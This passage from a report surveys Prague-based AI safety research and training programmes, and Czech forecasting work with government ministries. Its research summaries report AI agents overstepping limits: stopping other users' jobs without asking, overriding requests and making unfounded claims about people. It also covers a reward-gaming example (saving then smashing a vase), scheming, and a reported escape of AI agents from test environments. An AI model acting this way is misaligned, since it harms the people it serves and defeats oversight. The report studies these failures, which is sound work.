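Some studies suggest that style still strongly influences AI judgments. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had recent models review different versions of scientific papers. The models favoured writing associated with native English speakers, by a ratio of 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This result makes it more plausible that the bias against human writing is partly a familiar prejudice against certain groups of people, a possibility Laurito and colleagues had left open. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred papers by AI. When a language model polished human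 papers without changing their content, their scores improved and most features of their style moved closer to those of AI papers.

Other results suggest the opposite. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), GPT-4o reviewed 480 human papers and 60 that people had written with help from AI. It was more generous to both groups than human reviewers were, but did not especially favour the AI-assisted papers. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between literary passages by humans and AI. They chose the AI passage about half of the time without labels, about 40% of the time when it was labelled as AI, and more than 60% of the time when it was wrongly labelled as human. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated its own tests in January 2026 and found that newer models favoured algorithms over human experts less often than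 the 2024 versions had.

The bias therefore looks like a preference for a certain kind of prose rather than for other machines. Current models may still have some of it, but the 89% figure shouldn't be used to describe them. The original data and code are public, so someone could test current models fairly easily.

### Teams that share a goal

ACS makes the larger claim that AI systems can produce bad results together even when none of them has an individual flaw, such as a shopping assistant's bias.

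In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared one AI agent with a team of agents that all ran on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy. The clients' problems came from real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. For example, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two, the AI wrote a program that recommended news articles and one that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

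With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents for the client but worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale for the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some had refused the job, which earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. An AI did this grading, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals blind. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38.

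The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager splits up a job, an agent assigned only the financial projections doesn't consider whom the plan might hurt. Second, when some agents raised concerns by email, the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had developed a more balanced method itself.

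The gap varied a lot between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 for sepsis, on a scale from 0 to 1. For news it stayed at 0.142. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no gap. This is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

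*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the same researchers, found that better training of individual models doesn't reliably solve the problem, although the results for Opus 4.5 had given some hope that it would. The researchers gave the two software tasks to teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models.

In the sepsis task, the program should catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so it has to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the first goal. Even if it discharges the other 73 at $500 each, the average is $1,445. The agents have to decide which goal matters more, and they know that a missed case is fatal.

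Programs by teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs by the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only five for the older Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team did on another task.

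Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Agents working alone scored 24 points higher on safety on average, but the advantage fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had done these three things. The AI that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. It had to support every label with a quotation, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for negligence in the runs that went badly. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the news results less well.

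A group chat helped only sometimes, and having agents review one another's work made no reliable difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. This worked for almost every model, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on news.

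### Agents that serve different people

All of these agents worked for the same client. ACS's founders were more interested in boundaries between systems with different goals, such as two people whose assistants are trying to book the same appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce. Researchers divide a computing budget, programmers compete to get their code into a release, patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends order food or book a trip together. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

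These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with information spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, one friend had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

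Much of this was poor coordination rather than selfishness. With the computing budget, fewer agents did anything as the group grew. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents acted, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it paid. More communication wasn't always better. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message one another and had to rely on shared notes.

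Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, an agent overrode someone's request in at least 65% of team runs with each model. In more than half of the runs with the two Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgement.

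The remedies were again simple but differed between settings. Clearer instructions to the clinic's agents raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For group bookings, appointing a leader didn't help, but a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages did. When the researchers reran the bookings that Opus 5's teams had got wrong, 73% succeeded with the rule and 46% without it.

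These findings count against AI delegates, one of the remedies that Kulveit and his co-authors proposed for gradual disempowerment. If every tenant and landlord had a delegate, the delegates would constantly compete for scarce things, and good intentions towards their own users wouldn't be enough. The alternative in the experiment was one agent for everyone, but then somebody has to decide whose requests matter most, a political problem that the scores don't measure. The researchers had assigned a value to every computing job. In a real city, making that decision would give whoever ran the agent a great deal of power.

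Agents can also get in one another's way because they are so similar, as Kulveit suspected in his essay on the Pando grove. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added one sentence to a routing tip, warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

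### Crowds that follow the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used methods from physics to study larger groups. Three of them have posts at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. The team gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. They did this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

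One formula described nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses opinion A is ½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Here m is the group's current opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B, h is the agent's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly the agent follows the others. The same formula describes how tiny magnets in a piece of iron line up.

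Suppose that β is 2 and the agents lean slightly towards A, with h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group will tend to settle on A. Now suppose that only five of the 50 agents support A, which makes m equal to −0.8. An agent then chooses A only 6% of the time. That is less than the current 10% support, so support for A falls further and the group stays with an opinion that its members would not have chosen by themselves. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.4, an agent would choose A 17% of the time and the group would drift back to A. At this value of β, the group drifts back when h is above about 0.27.

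For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. Somebody could exploit this by adding agents that never change their minds and later removing them. In some cases, adding agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to shift the group's opinion permanently. In others, no manipulation worked. Gemma's agents, for example, always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever opinions the group started with.

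"Misalignment" is a strong word for what the experiment measured, which is whether a group ends up against its model's usual leaning. This can be harmless, as when a group settles on dogs although the model prefers cats. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments and no memory of earlier rounds, and could answer only with an opinion. The commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. An agent that could think about the question, or had a user who cared about the answer, might conform much less. The results are better evidence of how a group can get stuck than of how often this happens in real groups.

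### From small teams to institutions

These experiments support the basic idea behind ACS, that good behaviour in a single AI doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. The problem appears in several settings with current models, which weakens the hope that someone can solve alignment for one AI and leave everything else for later.

These experiments give less support to the idea that the field needs a new mathematics of wholes and parts. The remedies that worked were a person in charge of safety, written requirements and a rule to read messages before paying, all of which are familiar management practices. De Marzo and colleagues used a mathematical theory, but they took it largely unchanged from physics, and the groups they studied have no goals of their own in Kulveit's sense.

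The central claim of gradual disempowerment remains untested. Kulveit and his co-authors think institutions serve people largely because they need them, but none of these experiments included an institution that depended on people. The researchers set the goals, the agents worked on them briefly, and the people in the scenarios could not strike, vote or take their money elsewhere. In the software tasks, a safer program earned a lower business score by design, so a company that put an agent in charge of safety would have hurt its business. A closer test would let simulated companies compete for many rounds, free to dismiss their human staff and their safety lead, and record how many kept them.

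## Residencies, schools and the case for gathering researchers in one place

Few researchers work on the alignment of whole systems, so anyone who wants experiments with simulated companies must first find more researchers. Organisers in and around Prague have tried several ways to bring newcomers into AI safety and related subjects. Epistea invited visitors to share a house for an autumn. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School teaches a large group for four days. In 2026 a team called AFFINE took 30 people to a château for a month to study the alignment of superintelligence.

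### A season in one house

The Prague Fall Season grew out of EAGxPrague, a regional conference for effective altruists. Most of the season's team had run the conference and thought it a shame that everyone was in town for only a weekend, so they decided to extend the gathering to twelve weeks.

According to the Prague Fall Season website, when effective altruists hold a big conference in London or San Francisco, many people who might work together are briefly in the same city, and some arrange extra events. Then they go home, because nobody has told them that staying longer is worthwhile or prepared anywhere for them to work. The season's organisers wanted to announce a place and a period well in advance, so that people would come because they expected others to come. Game theorists call such a meeting place a Schelling point. The organisers also saw seasons as an alternative to moving.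 A researcher could live in Lisbon, spend the autumn in Prague and go to the San Francisco Bay Area in winter, if people there started their own season.

The 2022 residents received a stipend, travel costs, accommodation and a desk, and could attend events such as four CFAR workshops on rationality. They didn't need a finished plan, and the organisers welcomed people who worked remotely and wanted a change of scenery, or who had a big decision to make. Epistea (2023) counted 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors between September and December. The organisers had hoped that an average of 30 to 60 extra people would stay for longer periods, so they probably fell a little short unless some visitors stayed for weeks. But they had estimated that only about 20 people in Prague worked full-time in or with such organisations, so the residents alone more than doubled that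 number for a while.

For 2023, Epistea narrowed its focus to existential risk, epistemics and rationality, dropping effective altruism in general. It also asked visitors to help pay for the house. The residency now ran for ten weeks, from 18 September to 25 November. The organisers relied less on chance meetings than they had the year before, and looked for six to ten teams of three to five people, each with a project that would take at least 20 hours a week and end in something like a paper, a workshop or a clear milestone. Shortly before the start, Prague Fall Season (2023) gave the expected number of residents as 30.

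Epistea compared the residency with MATS and PIBBSS but said that it would focus on clear thinking rather than alignment, though a project could serve both aims. One suggestion was an AI tool that helps two people find the belief on which their disagreement depends. Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023) explained that the rationality community had recently turned most of its attention to AI itself. Epistea thought that many of the dangers of powerful AI depend on how well people think, especially in groups, and that too few people were working on this. Its 2019 workshop had already covered group reasoning, along with ideas about the mind as a collection of agents.

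Epistea doesn't seem to have published an account of what the 2023 teams produced, and there is no sign of a later season. The organisers had called the season a new model for building a movement, so the lack of a successor suggests the model was hard to sustain, though the reason could have been funding or tired staff.

Parts of the idea survived in shorter events. Anna Gajdova and Kulveit announced an experimental summer workshop on collective cognition in March 2025. EAGxPrague took place again that May, followed by a two-and-a-half-day hackathon for people willing to stay. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague* (2025), around 50 people joined a session on how AI could change the risk of nuclear war.

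The closest successor is probably the residency at Hostačov, a sixteenth-century château about 70 minutes from Prague. Hostačov's *An open residency* (2026) invited people working on AI, governance and philosophy to spend up to three weeks there in July 2026. *Programming from July through early September 2026* (2026) scheduled the residency before and after the summer school so that people could move between the château and Prague. Guests could come for a few days and did not have to produce anything.

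### Four days of lectures

The summer school began in 2018 and has kept almost the same format. Of the Prague organisations that now support it, only the effective altruism association is older. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's notes on the first edition, covers about 15 hours of talks. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Kulveit on his podcast, taught methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Other speakers discussed the foundations of rational choice, the limits of human reasoning and the side effects of AI.

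Victoria Krakovna's talk on side effects gives an idea of the level. Developers can't list everything an AI should leave alone, so they might penalise it for any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the AI earns a reward for saving it. Without the AI, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a difference. The AI can get the reward and avoid the penalty by saving the vase and then smashing it. Relative reachability, another method, removes this incentive by penalising the AI only when it makes some state of the world harder to reach. Saving the vase brings no penalty, because people can still break it later, so the AI has no reason to smash it.

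A school this short has limits. The attendee wrote that the memories were already fading after three days, and that several people had asked one speaker what his talk meant. A commenter contrasted the school, which had lectures, coffee breaks and the backing of a university, with AI Safety Camp, which was to take place in Prague that October. Participants in the camp would spend most of their time on their own research, with no talks by senior researchers.

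Later editions followed at irregular intervals. *prg.ai newsletter #25* (2022) listed one for 4 to 7 August 2022, and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2024) announced its fourth for July 2024. The fifth took place from 22 to 25 July 2025 and was planned for 120 participants, according to the title of its grant, which Longterm Wiki copied from a public database. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) had speakers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and, by video, Anthropic, and added gradual disempowerment to the programme. In late June it still had free places and some travel funding.

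Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Kulveit and Vojta Kovařík announced the sixth edition on 20 May 2026, less than eight weeks before its planned start. The known details of the programme come from this announcement, which they wrote before confirming the speakers. They wanted participants who already understood how current systems work: researchers, doctoral students, people working on machine learning outside universities, and talented students.

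The Human-Aligned AI Summer School planned to spend more time on real AI systems than it had in 2018. Participants would discuss how companies turn a trained language model into an assistant with a particular character, then train it further on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They would also discuss how to understand such a model by examining its internal workings or by studying its behaviour, as Kulveit does in his work on the "psychology" of chatbots. Another topic was evidence that capable systems tend to represent the world in similar ways. The organisers also wanted to compare the classic arguments for AI risk with a decade of evidence. One of these arguments is that an AI might scheme, which means hiding its real goals from its makers.

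The organisers say they teach approaches and frameworks more than recent results, which makes sense for a four-day school. A physicist can learn which problems exist and which suit a physicist, then look for a longer programme. This also makes the school's effect hard to trace, because whatever the physicist achieves later will owe more to that programme.

### A month on the hardest problem

AFFINE's founder, Mateusz Bagiński, studied cognitive science and was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. His team held the Superintelligence Alignment Seminar at Hostačov from 28 April to 28 May 2026. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts invited others to take part remotely (*Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*).

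AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* told applicants that they would spend the whole month studying and debating, not attempting new research. Each participant would choose a topic from a list, read about it, discuss it and then try to teach it to someone. The team built an app in which people marked the topics they could explain, so that others could book a session with them. This reduced the need for experienced mentors, who are scarce in the field. AFFINE scheduled talks and workshops on four days a week and left two more for sessions that participants ran. The mentors included Kulveit, Richard Ngo and Abram Demski, who had also taught at the first summer school.

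The organisers found it hard to stop people from trying to impress them. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, which the team published a month later, participants still believed they would be judged on their output and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant described a compulsory meeting halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were paying far too much attention to presentable results. The team concluded that it should have stated its purpose more clearly from the start and scheduled less. It at first considered the presence of participants who wanted to work on policy or public communication a mistake in a theory seminar. Those participants later reported that they had learned more there than at events on AI governance, and AFFINE now wants to invite such people deliberately.

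Before the seminar began, Johannes Mayer questioned its design in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He argued that the team had no account of what makes somebody good at alignment research. In his experience, newcomers rarely try to solve the hard problems. They study linear algebra instead, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Mayer feared that a month of reading would give them another way to avoid those problems. Bagiński answered that people first need to know what others have tried and why it failed. He hoped to teach the research skills afterwards, in an eleven-month fellowship for about ten participants, though he did not expect most people to acquire them.

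Much of the plan's expected value therefore depended on the fellowship. The organisers had estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44% of the value of their full plan, and the seminar with a minimal fellowship 70%. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, warned that much of what people learned in a month might be wasted without longer support. About a month after the seminar, AFFINE had scheduled a second one for January but was still only planning a fellowship. Mayer's objection remains strong as long as most participants go home after the reading.

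Ngo supported the project but disliked some of its selection criteria. He thought a preference for good team players could exclude some of the best scientists, and that people who mainly want to save the world are often worse at open-ended theory than people who find the problem interesting. An organiser replied that they wanted to keep out only those who would block good conversation, and that "the weird genius with odd social norms" was welcome.

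### Does the field neglect superintelligence?

AFFINE's organisers wrote that AI safety organisations systematically neglect the alignment of superintelligence and spend their resources on monitoring, steering and measuring much weaker systems. In their view, funders and employers reward results that outsiders can easily recognise, and most training programmes want such results within months. Nobody yet knows how to state the main problem properly, so a newcomer who needs a result that quickly has to accept someone else's version of it and solve a smaller problem.

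Several researchers agreed. Lucius Bushnaq said that MATS graduates often seemed never to have heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard, and that course curricula contained almost nothing on it. Kaarel Hänni complained that most programmes train people to write code for AI companies or papers for machine learning conferences. Both commented in support of AFFINE's funding request and later served as mentors, so they are not neutral. But they know the field well, and their explanation in terms of incentives is plausible.

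Researchers who measure current systems have good replies. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, identifies the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards as the common theme. Someone who has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release can't wait for a theory of minds. Researchers can also use experiments to find out when they are wrong. Benson-Tilsen conceded that people who study superintelligence get no such feedback from the systems in question and have to rely on careful reasoning instead. A group that reasons badly could spend years on a mistake without noticing.

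Others hope today's systems will help to align stronger ones, which would make it sensible to work on today's systems first. AFFINE's organisers answer that it is very hard to judge intellectual work you couldn't do yourself. They also expect AI to improve faster at problems with a clear right answer than at finding the right question, which would make people who can find the right question the bottleneck.

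The organisers are probably right that a programme with a deadline pushes people towards smaller problems. But moving many researchers to the larger one may not help, because a neglected problem may also be one that nobody can make progress on. Benson-Tilsen, who recommended funding AFFINE, guessed that alignment is too hard for humans to solve any time soon. Sandy Tanwisuth, who has worked with several AI safety organisations, called the experimental work essential and wanted a separate route for people who explore questions without quick results. A route for 30 people a year takes little away from the rest of the field, so a funder could accept Tanwisuth's proposal without accepting all of the organisers' criticism.

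### How would anyone know that a programme worked?

On a scale from one to ten, AFFINE's participants gave the seminar 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers wrote that the numbers don't matter, and warned that people who focus on a score for too long start to work to raise it. They had said in advance that the programme would very likely produce no promising research, and that the real disappointment would be if it didn't produce people who understood alignment deeply.

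That is a reasonable goal, but the survey can't show whether AFFINE reached it, because people who have misunderstood a subject can be as pleased with their progress as people who have understood it. The organisers could ask participants to explain the problem in writing before and after the seminar, and have outside researchers grade the texts without knowing which came first.

PIBBSS published a more detailed evaluation of its 2023 fellowship. The fellowship pairs people who study natural or social systems, such as neuroscientists and philosophers, with mentors from alignment research. It had ties to Epistea and ACS, and that year all the fellows spent six weeks at Fixed Point in Prague after working remotely for the first half. They left in mid-September, just before the Epistea residents arrived.

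*Retrospective* (Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, 2024) describes 18 fellows and 11 mentors and lists a project for each fellow, including projects that had not fully succeeded. One fellow submitted no written work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed making AI developers liable for the risks they create, with punitive damages for disasters too large to insure. Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which hunt as a colony, and tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that single models lack. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with a set of desirable properties and found one with many but not all of them.

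The fellows' comments support bringing people together. One wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague and found the house very good for concentration. Another worked with seven people they would not otherwise have worked with. Ammann and Nešić selected the comments and published them anonymously, so they are examples of what can happen but don't indicate how often it does.

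The two organisers thought the 2023 fellowship went better than the first one in 2022. They had added six weeks spent together, three written reports from each fellow and a final symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. But the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, and would probably have written better papers under the old programme too. The comparison between the two years therefore doesn't show how much the changes helped.

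Career records have a similar weakness. PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places where past fellows went. It doesn't give the share of fellows who stayed in AI safety, and some would have found such jobs anyway. Suppose, to take invented figures, that nine of 18 fellows work in the field two years later, and so do seven of 18 similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. A list of careers would include all nine fellows, but the comparison would suggest that the programme added only two researchers, and chance could easily explain even that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, PIBBSS would need about 300 people in each group, which would take about 17 years at 18 fellows a year.

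Programmes could get an answer sooner by pooling their records and choosing at random among applicants they consider equally good. AFFINE could also test the value of gathering people in one place, because it already has an online version. If it randomly assigned applicants to the château or the online group, comparing the two groups a year later would show what the month together had added. None of the Prague programmes seems to have tried this.

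Even clear evidence for gathering researchers in one house would not show that the house has to be in Prague. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), for example, advertised for an events organiser in the United States or Canada in early 2026 and chose Cape Town for its first winter fellowship.

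## Czech Priorities and the Czech state

Contacts in Czech ministries are useful only in the Czech Republic, whereas a fellowship can move to Cape Town. People who worry about advanced AI could use such contacts to help officials reason better about the future, whatever the subject, or to argue for particular AI safety policies. Czech Priorities, which split off from the local effective altruism group in 2018, has tried to improve officials' reasoning, and its staff have been frank about the results. There is much less evidence that anyone in Prague has pressed the state for AI safety policies.

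### Finding good forecasters

Czech Priorities took up forecasting because reliable predictions about covid were scarce. In 2021 it ran a tournament called OPTIONS with money from the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, a state body that funds research and innovation. The staff wanted to find people who could produce useful forecasts quickly in a crisis, such as an epidemic, a cyberattack or an international conflict.

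Czech Priorities required the 848 people who registered to pass an online session on calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Of these, 534 passed and 238 completed all four ten-day rounds. Those who finished answered 24 questions that would resolve within four months, and spent about an hour on each. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency, the National Institute of Mental Health and other public bodies helped define the questions. Afterwards, Czech Priorities formed an expert team of 60 forecasters.

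The 30 people with the best Brier scores won between $100 and $1,500. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if at least 300,000 came | Score if fewer came |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

More than 430,000 came, so the bolder forecaster would have won by 0.15. She would have lost by 0.45 if fewer than 300,000 had come.

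The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if he says so. If he says 90% instead, he can expect 0.25, which is no better than saying 50%. Prizes for the top 30 weaken this incentive a little, because a forecaster in the middle of the table may need a lucky gamble to win one.

### Letting officials choose the questions

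The next tournament, FORPOL (Forecasting for Policy), ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with 54 questions. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded this one, and Czech Priorities worked with Metaculus. The staff developed almost all the questions with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments.

The staff approached officials instead of waiting for requests. They met each partner several times, and learned to ask what the officials needed before explaining what a forecasting question looks like. They then held a workshop to turn the partner's topic into precise questions, usually two to four. Forecasters had three weeks to discuss and answer them on a private Czech-language part of Metaculus. Finally, the staff wrote a report with the combined forecasts and the main reasons behind them, and held a follow-up meeting. They sometimes drafted emails for officials to send to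 colleagues about the results.

The topics were ordinary government business. The Ministry of Education asked about the demand for teachers and about children who start school a year late, the Ministry of Justice about forensic experts, and the Ministry of Health about the end of the pandemic. None of the 15 topics that Czech Priorities listed in March 2023 was about AI as such. The closest were the labour market, the future of industry and the digitisation of society. ChatGPT had come out only two months into the tournament, so it would be unfair to blame the officials for the omission. But a drawback of letting ministries choose the questions is that it limits the think tank to concerns they already have.

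Many of these were also hard to use in a contest. Officials liked to ask about the distant future, and the staff had to work with them to keep nearly every question from being long-term. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a 2035 forecast until 2035, so the forecasters get no feedback before then and the organisers can't award prizes for accuracy. Some topics produced no usable question, for instance because nobody collected the data. Czech Priorities advises other teams to drop such topics even when the ministry is keen on them.

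Participation fell over the six months from around 160 active forecasters a week to around 40. The staff blamed the length of the tournament, the complexity of the questions and the shortage of early results. The forecasts most likely to affect a decision were often about a narrow indicator, and many participants didn't want to spend hours reading up on it. Regular prizes for the best written reasoning did most to keep people involved. A commenter asked whether it helped forecasters to know that an official would use their work. The staff replied that forecasters clearly cared about this, but that it made little visible difference to turnout or accuracy.

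Czech Priorities planned to split the process in two. Short tournaments with attractive questions would find talented forecasters, and a standing group of more than 30 proven forecasters would answer the long-term, less attractive questions that ministries need answered. This is a sensible response to the drop in participation, but it assumes that people who are good at predicting the next four months are also good at predicting the next ten years, which short tournaments can't test.

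### What officials did with the forecasts

The best example of success predates FORPOL. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, widely circulated estimates put the number of refugees who would come to the Czech Republic by the end of the year in the tens of thousands. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' answers to build two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals. It included them in a study on integrating the refugees, written with the research organisation PAQ Research, and several ministries drew on the study when planning support for housing, schools and jobs. The actual number of arrivals fell between the two scenarios.

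This example helps show when officials listen to forecasts, but it is weak evidence of the team's usual accuracy because it is a single good forecast chosen by the people who made it. The ministries urgently needed a number, and they got it in a study they already had reason to read. Czech Priorities came to the same view and recommends forecasts that feed into work already under way. Partners who only found a topic interesting, or wanted support for their existing arguments, seldom acted on the results.

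FORPOL had modest effects. Czech Priorities reported that a few partners had acted on the forecasts. One used them in redesigning debt relief in Czechia, where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. Another, the Slovak Ministry of Finance, wanted to check its own judgement of how likely extreme outcomes were for the European economy. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their planning, but the staff had seen no evidence of this. Even among promising contacts, only about a quarter completed the process.

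The staff also found that probabilities were hard to fit into government documents. Officials don't want percentages in only one chapter of a strategy, so forecasts work better for issues that get their own paper. Officials liked having three to ten pages of reasoning alongside the numbers. Naming respected experts on the title page also helped, mainly with colleagues in other departments who had never heard of forecasting. Some of the experts refused to give probabilities, and a few argued that it couldn't be done.

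The organisers warned others not to expect large, measurable effects. Big decisions depend on so much data and negotiation that nobody can trace them to one forecast, and the decisions that can be traced tend to be small. This is probably true, but it also makes it hard to distinguish a programme with large effects from one without them.

The benefit for AI safety is even more indirect. An official who is used to probabilities may respond more sensibly to a small chance of a very large disaster, but nobody has tested whether practice on questions about teachers and foreclosures has that effect. Czech Priorities also chose not to work with foreign policy or intelligence bodies in FORPOL, partly because it had better contacts elsewhere. Those bodies may have the most reason of any part of the state to follow dangerous AI abroad.

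### Who has argued for AI safety policy?

There seems to be no public record of anyone from ACS or Czech Priorities advising a Czech ministry, the parliament or an EU institution on the risks of advanced AI. Czech Priorities' dealings with the EU have been about methods. Its staff joined a European Commission network of foresight practitioners and ran a calibration workshop for an EU centre on participatory democracy. They also talked to Petr Pavel about foresight during his successful presidential campaign.

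The group may have spoken privately with Czech officials, and Kulveit, who advised the Czech government during the pandemic, would know whom to contact. Still, the lack of a public record of such talks is striking, because most of the remedies proposed in the group's best-known paper need governments to carry them out. The cluster's clearest tie to a state is with Britain, where Ammann works for a government research agency.

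Officials have had some chances to hear from researchers. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Roundtable on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Foreign and Security Policy* (2025), the ministry met people from state institutions, universities, research institutes and think tanks in March 2025 and discussed topics including the use of AI in armed conflict. Members of the Prague cluster may have attended, but attending one roundtable would be weak evidence of influence.

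The Czechs who have warned about AI most openly come from outside the cluster. In *Cekame na AI Cernobyl ale nemusime* ("We are waiting for an AI Chernobyl but we don't have to") (Jourova 2026), former EU commissioner Věra Jourová called the spread of AI without rules or safety guarantees a global problem. She was preparing a report for the United Nations with former presidents and prime ministers at the time. She considers the UN the right body to deal with such problems, but admits that people have good reason to call it toothless.

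In *Máme se připravovat na AI apokalypsu?* ("Should we prepare for an AI apocalypse?"), Ferčíková Konečná (2026) argued for bringing AI back under human and institutional control while there is still time. Her article appeared in October 2026, after AI agents from several American companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to a caption in the article, PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has active supporters in the Czech Republic, but Czech politicians, with some exceptions, take little notice of the threat from AI.

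### The strategy, the law and the new offices

The Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO) coordinates Czech AI policy. Its main document is the Czech government's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030* (National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the Czech Republic 2030), which replaced a strategy from 2019. It covers research, education, the labour market, ethics and law, security, business, and public administration. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* dates the new strategy to July 2024 and puts state spending on AI research and development at 1.2 to 1.3 billion crowns (about €50 million) a year from 2021 to 2023.

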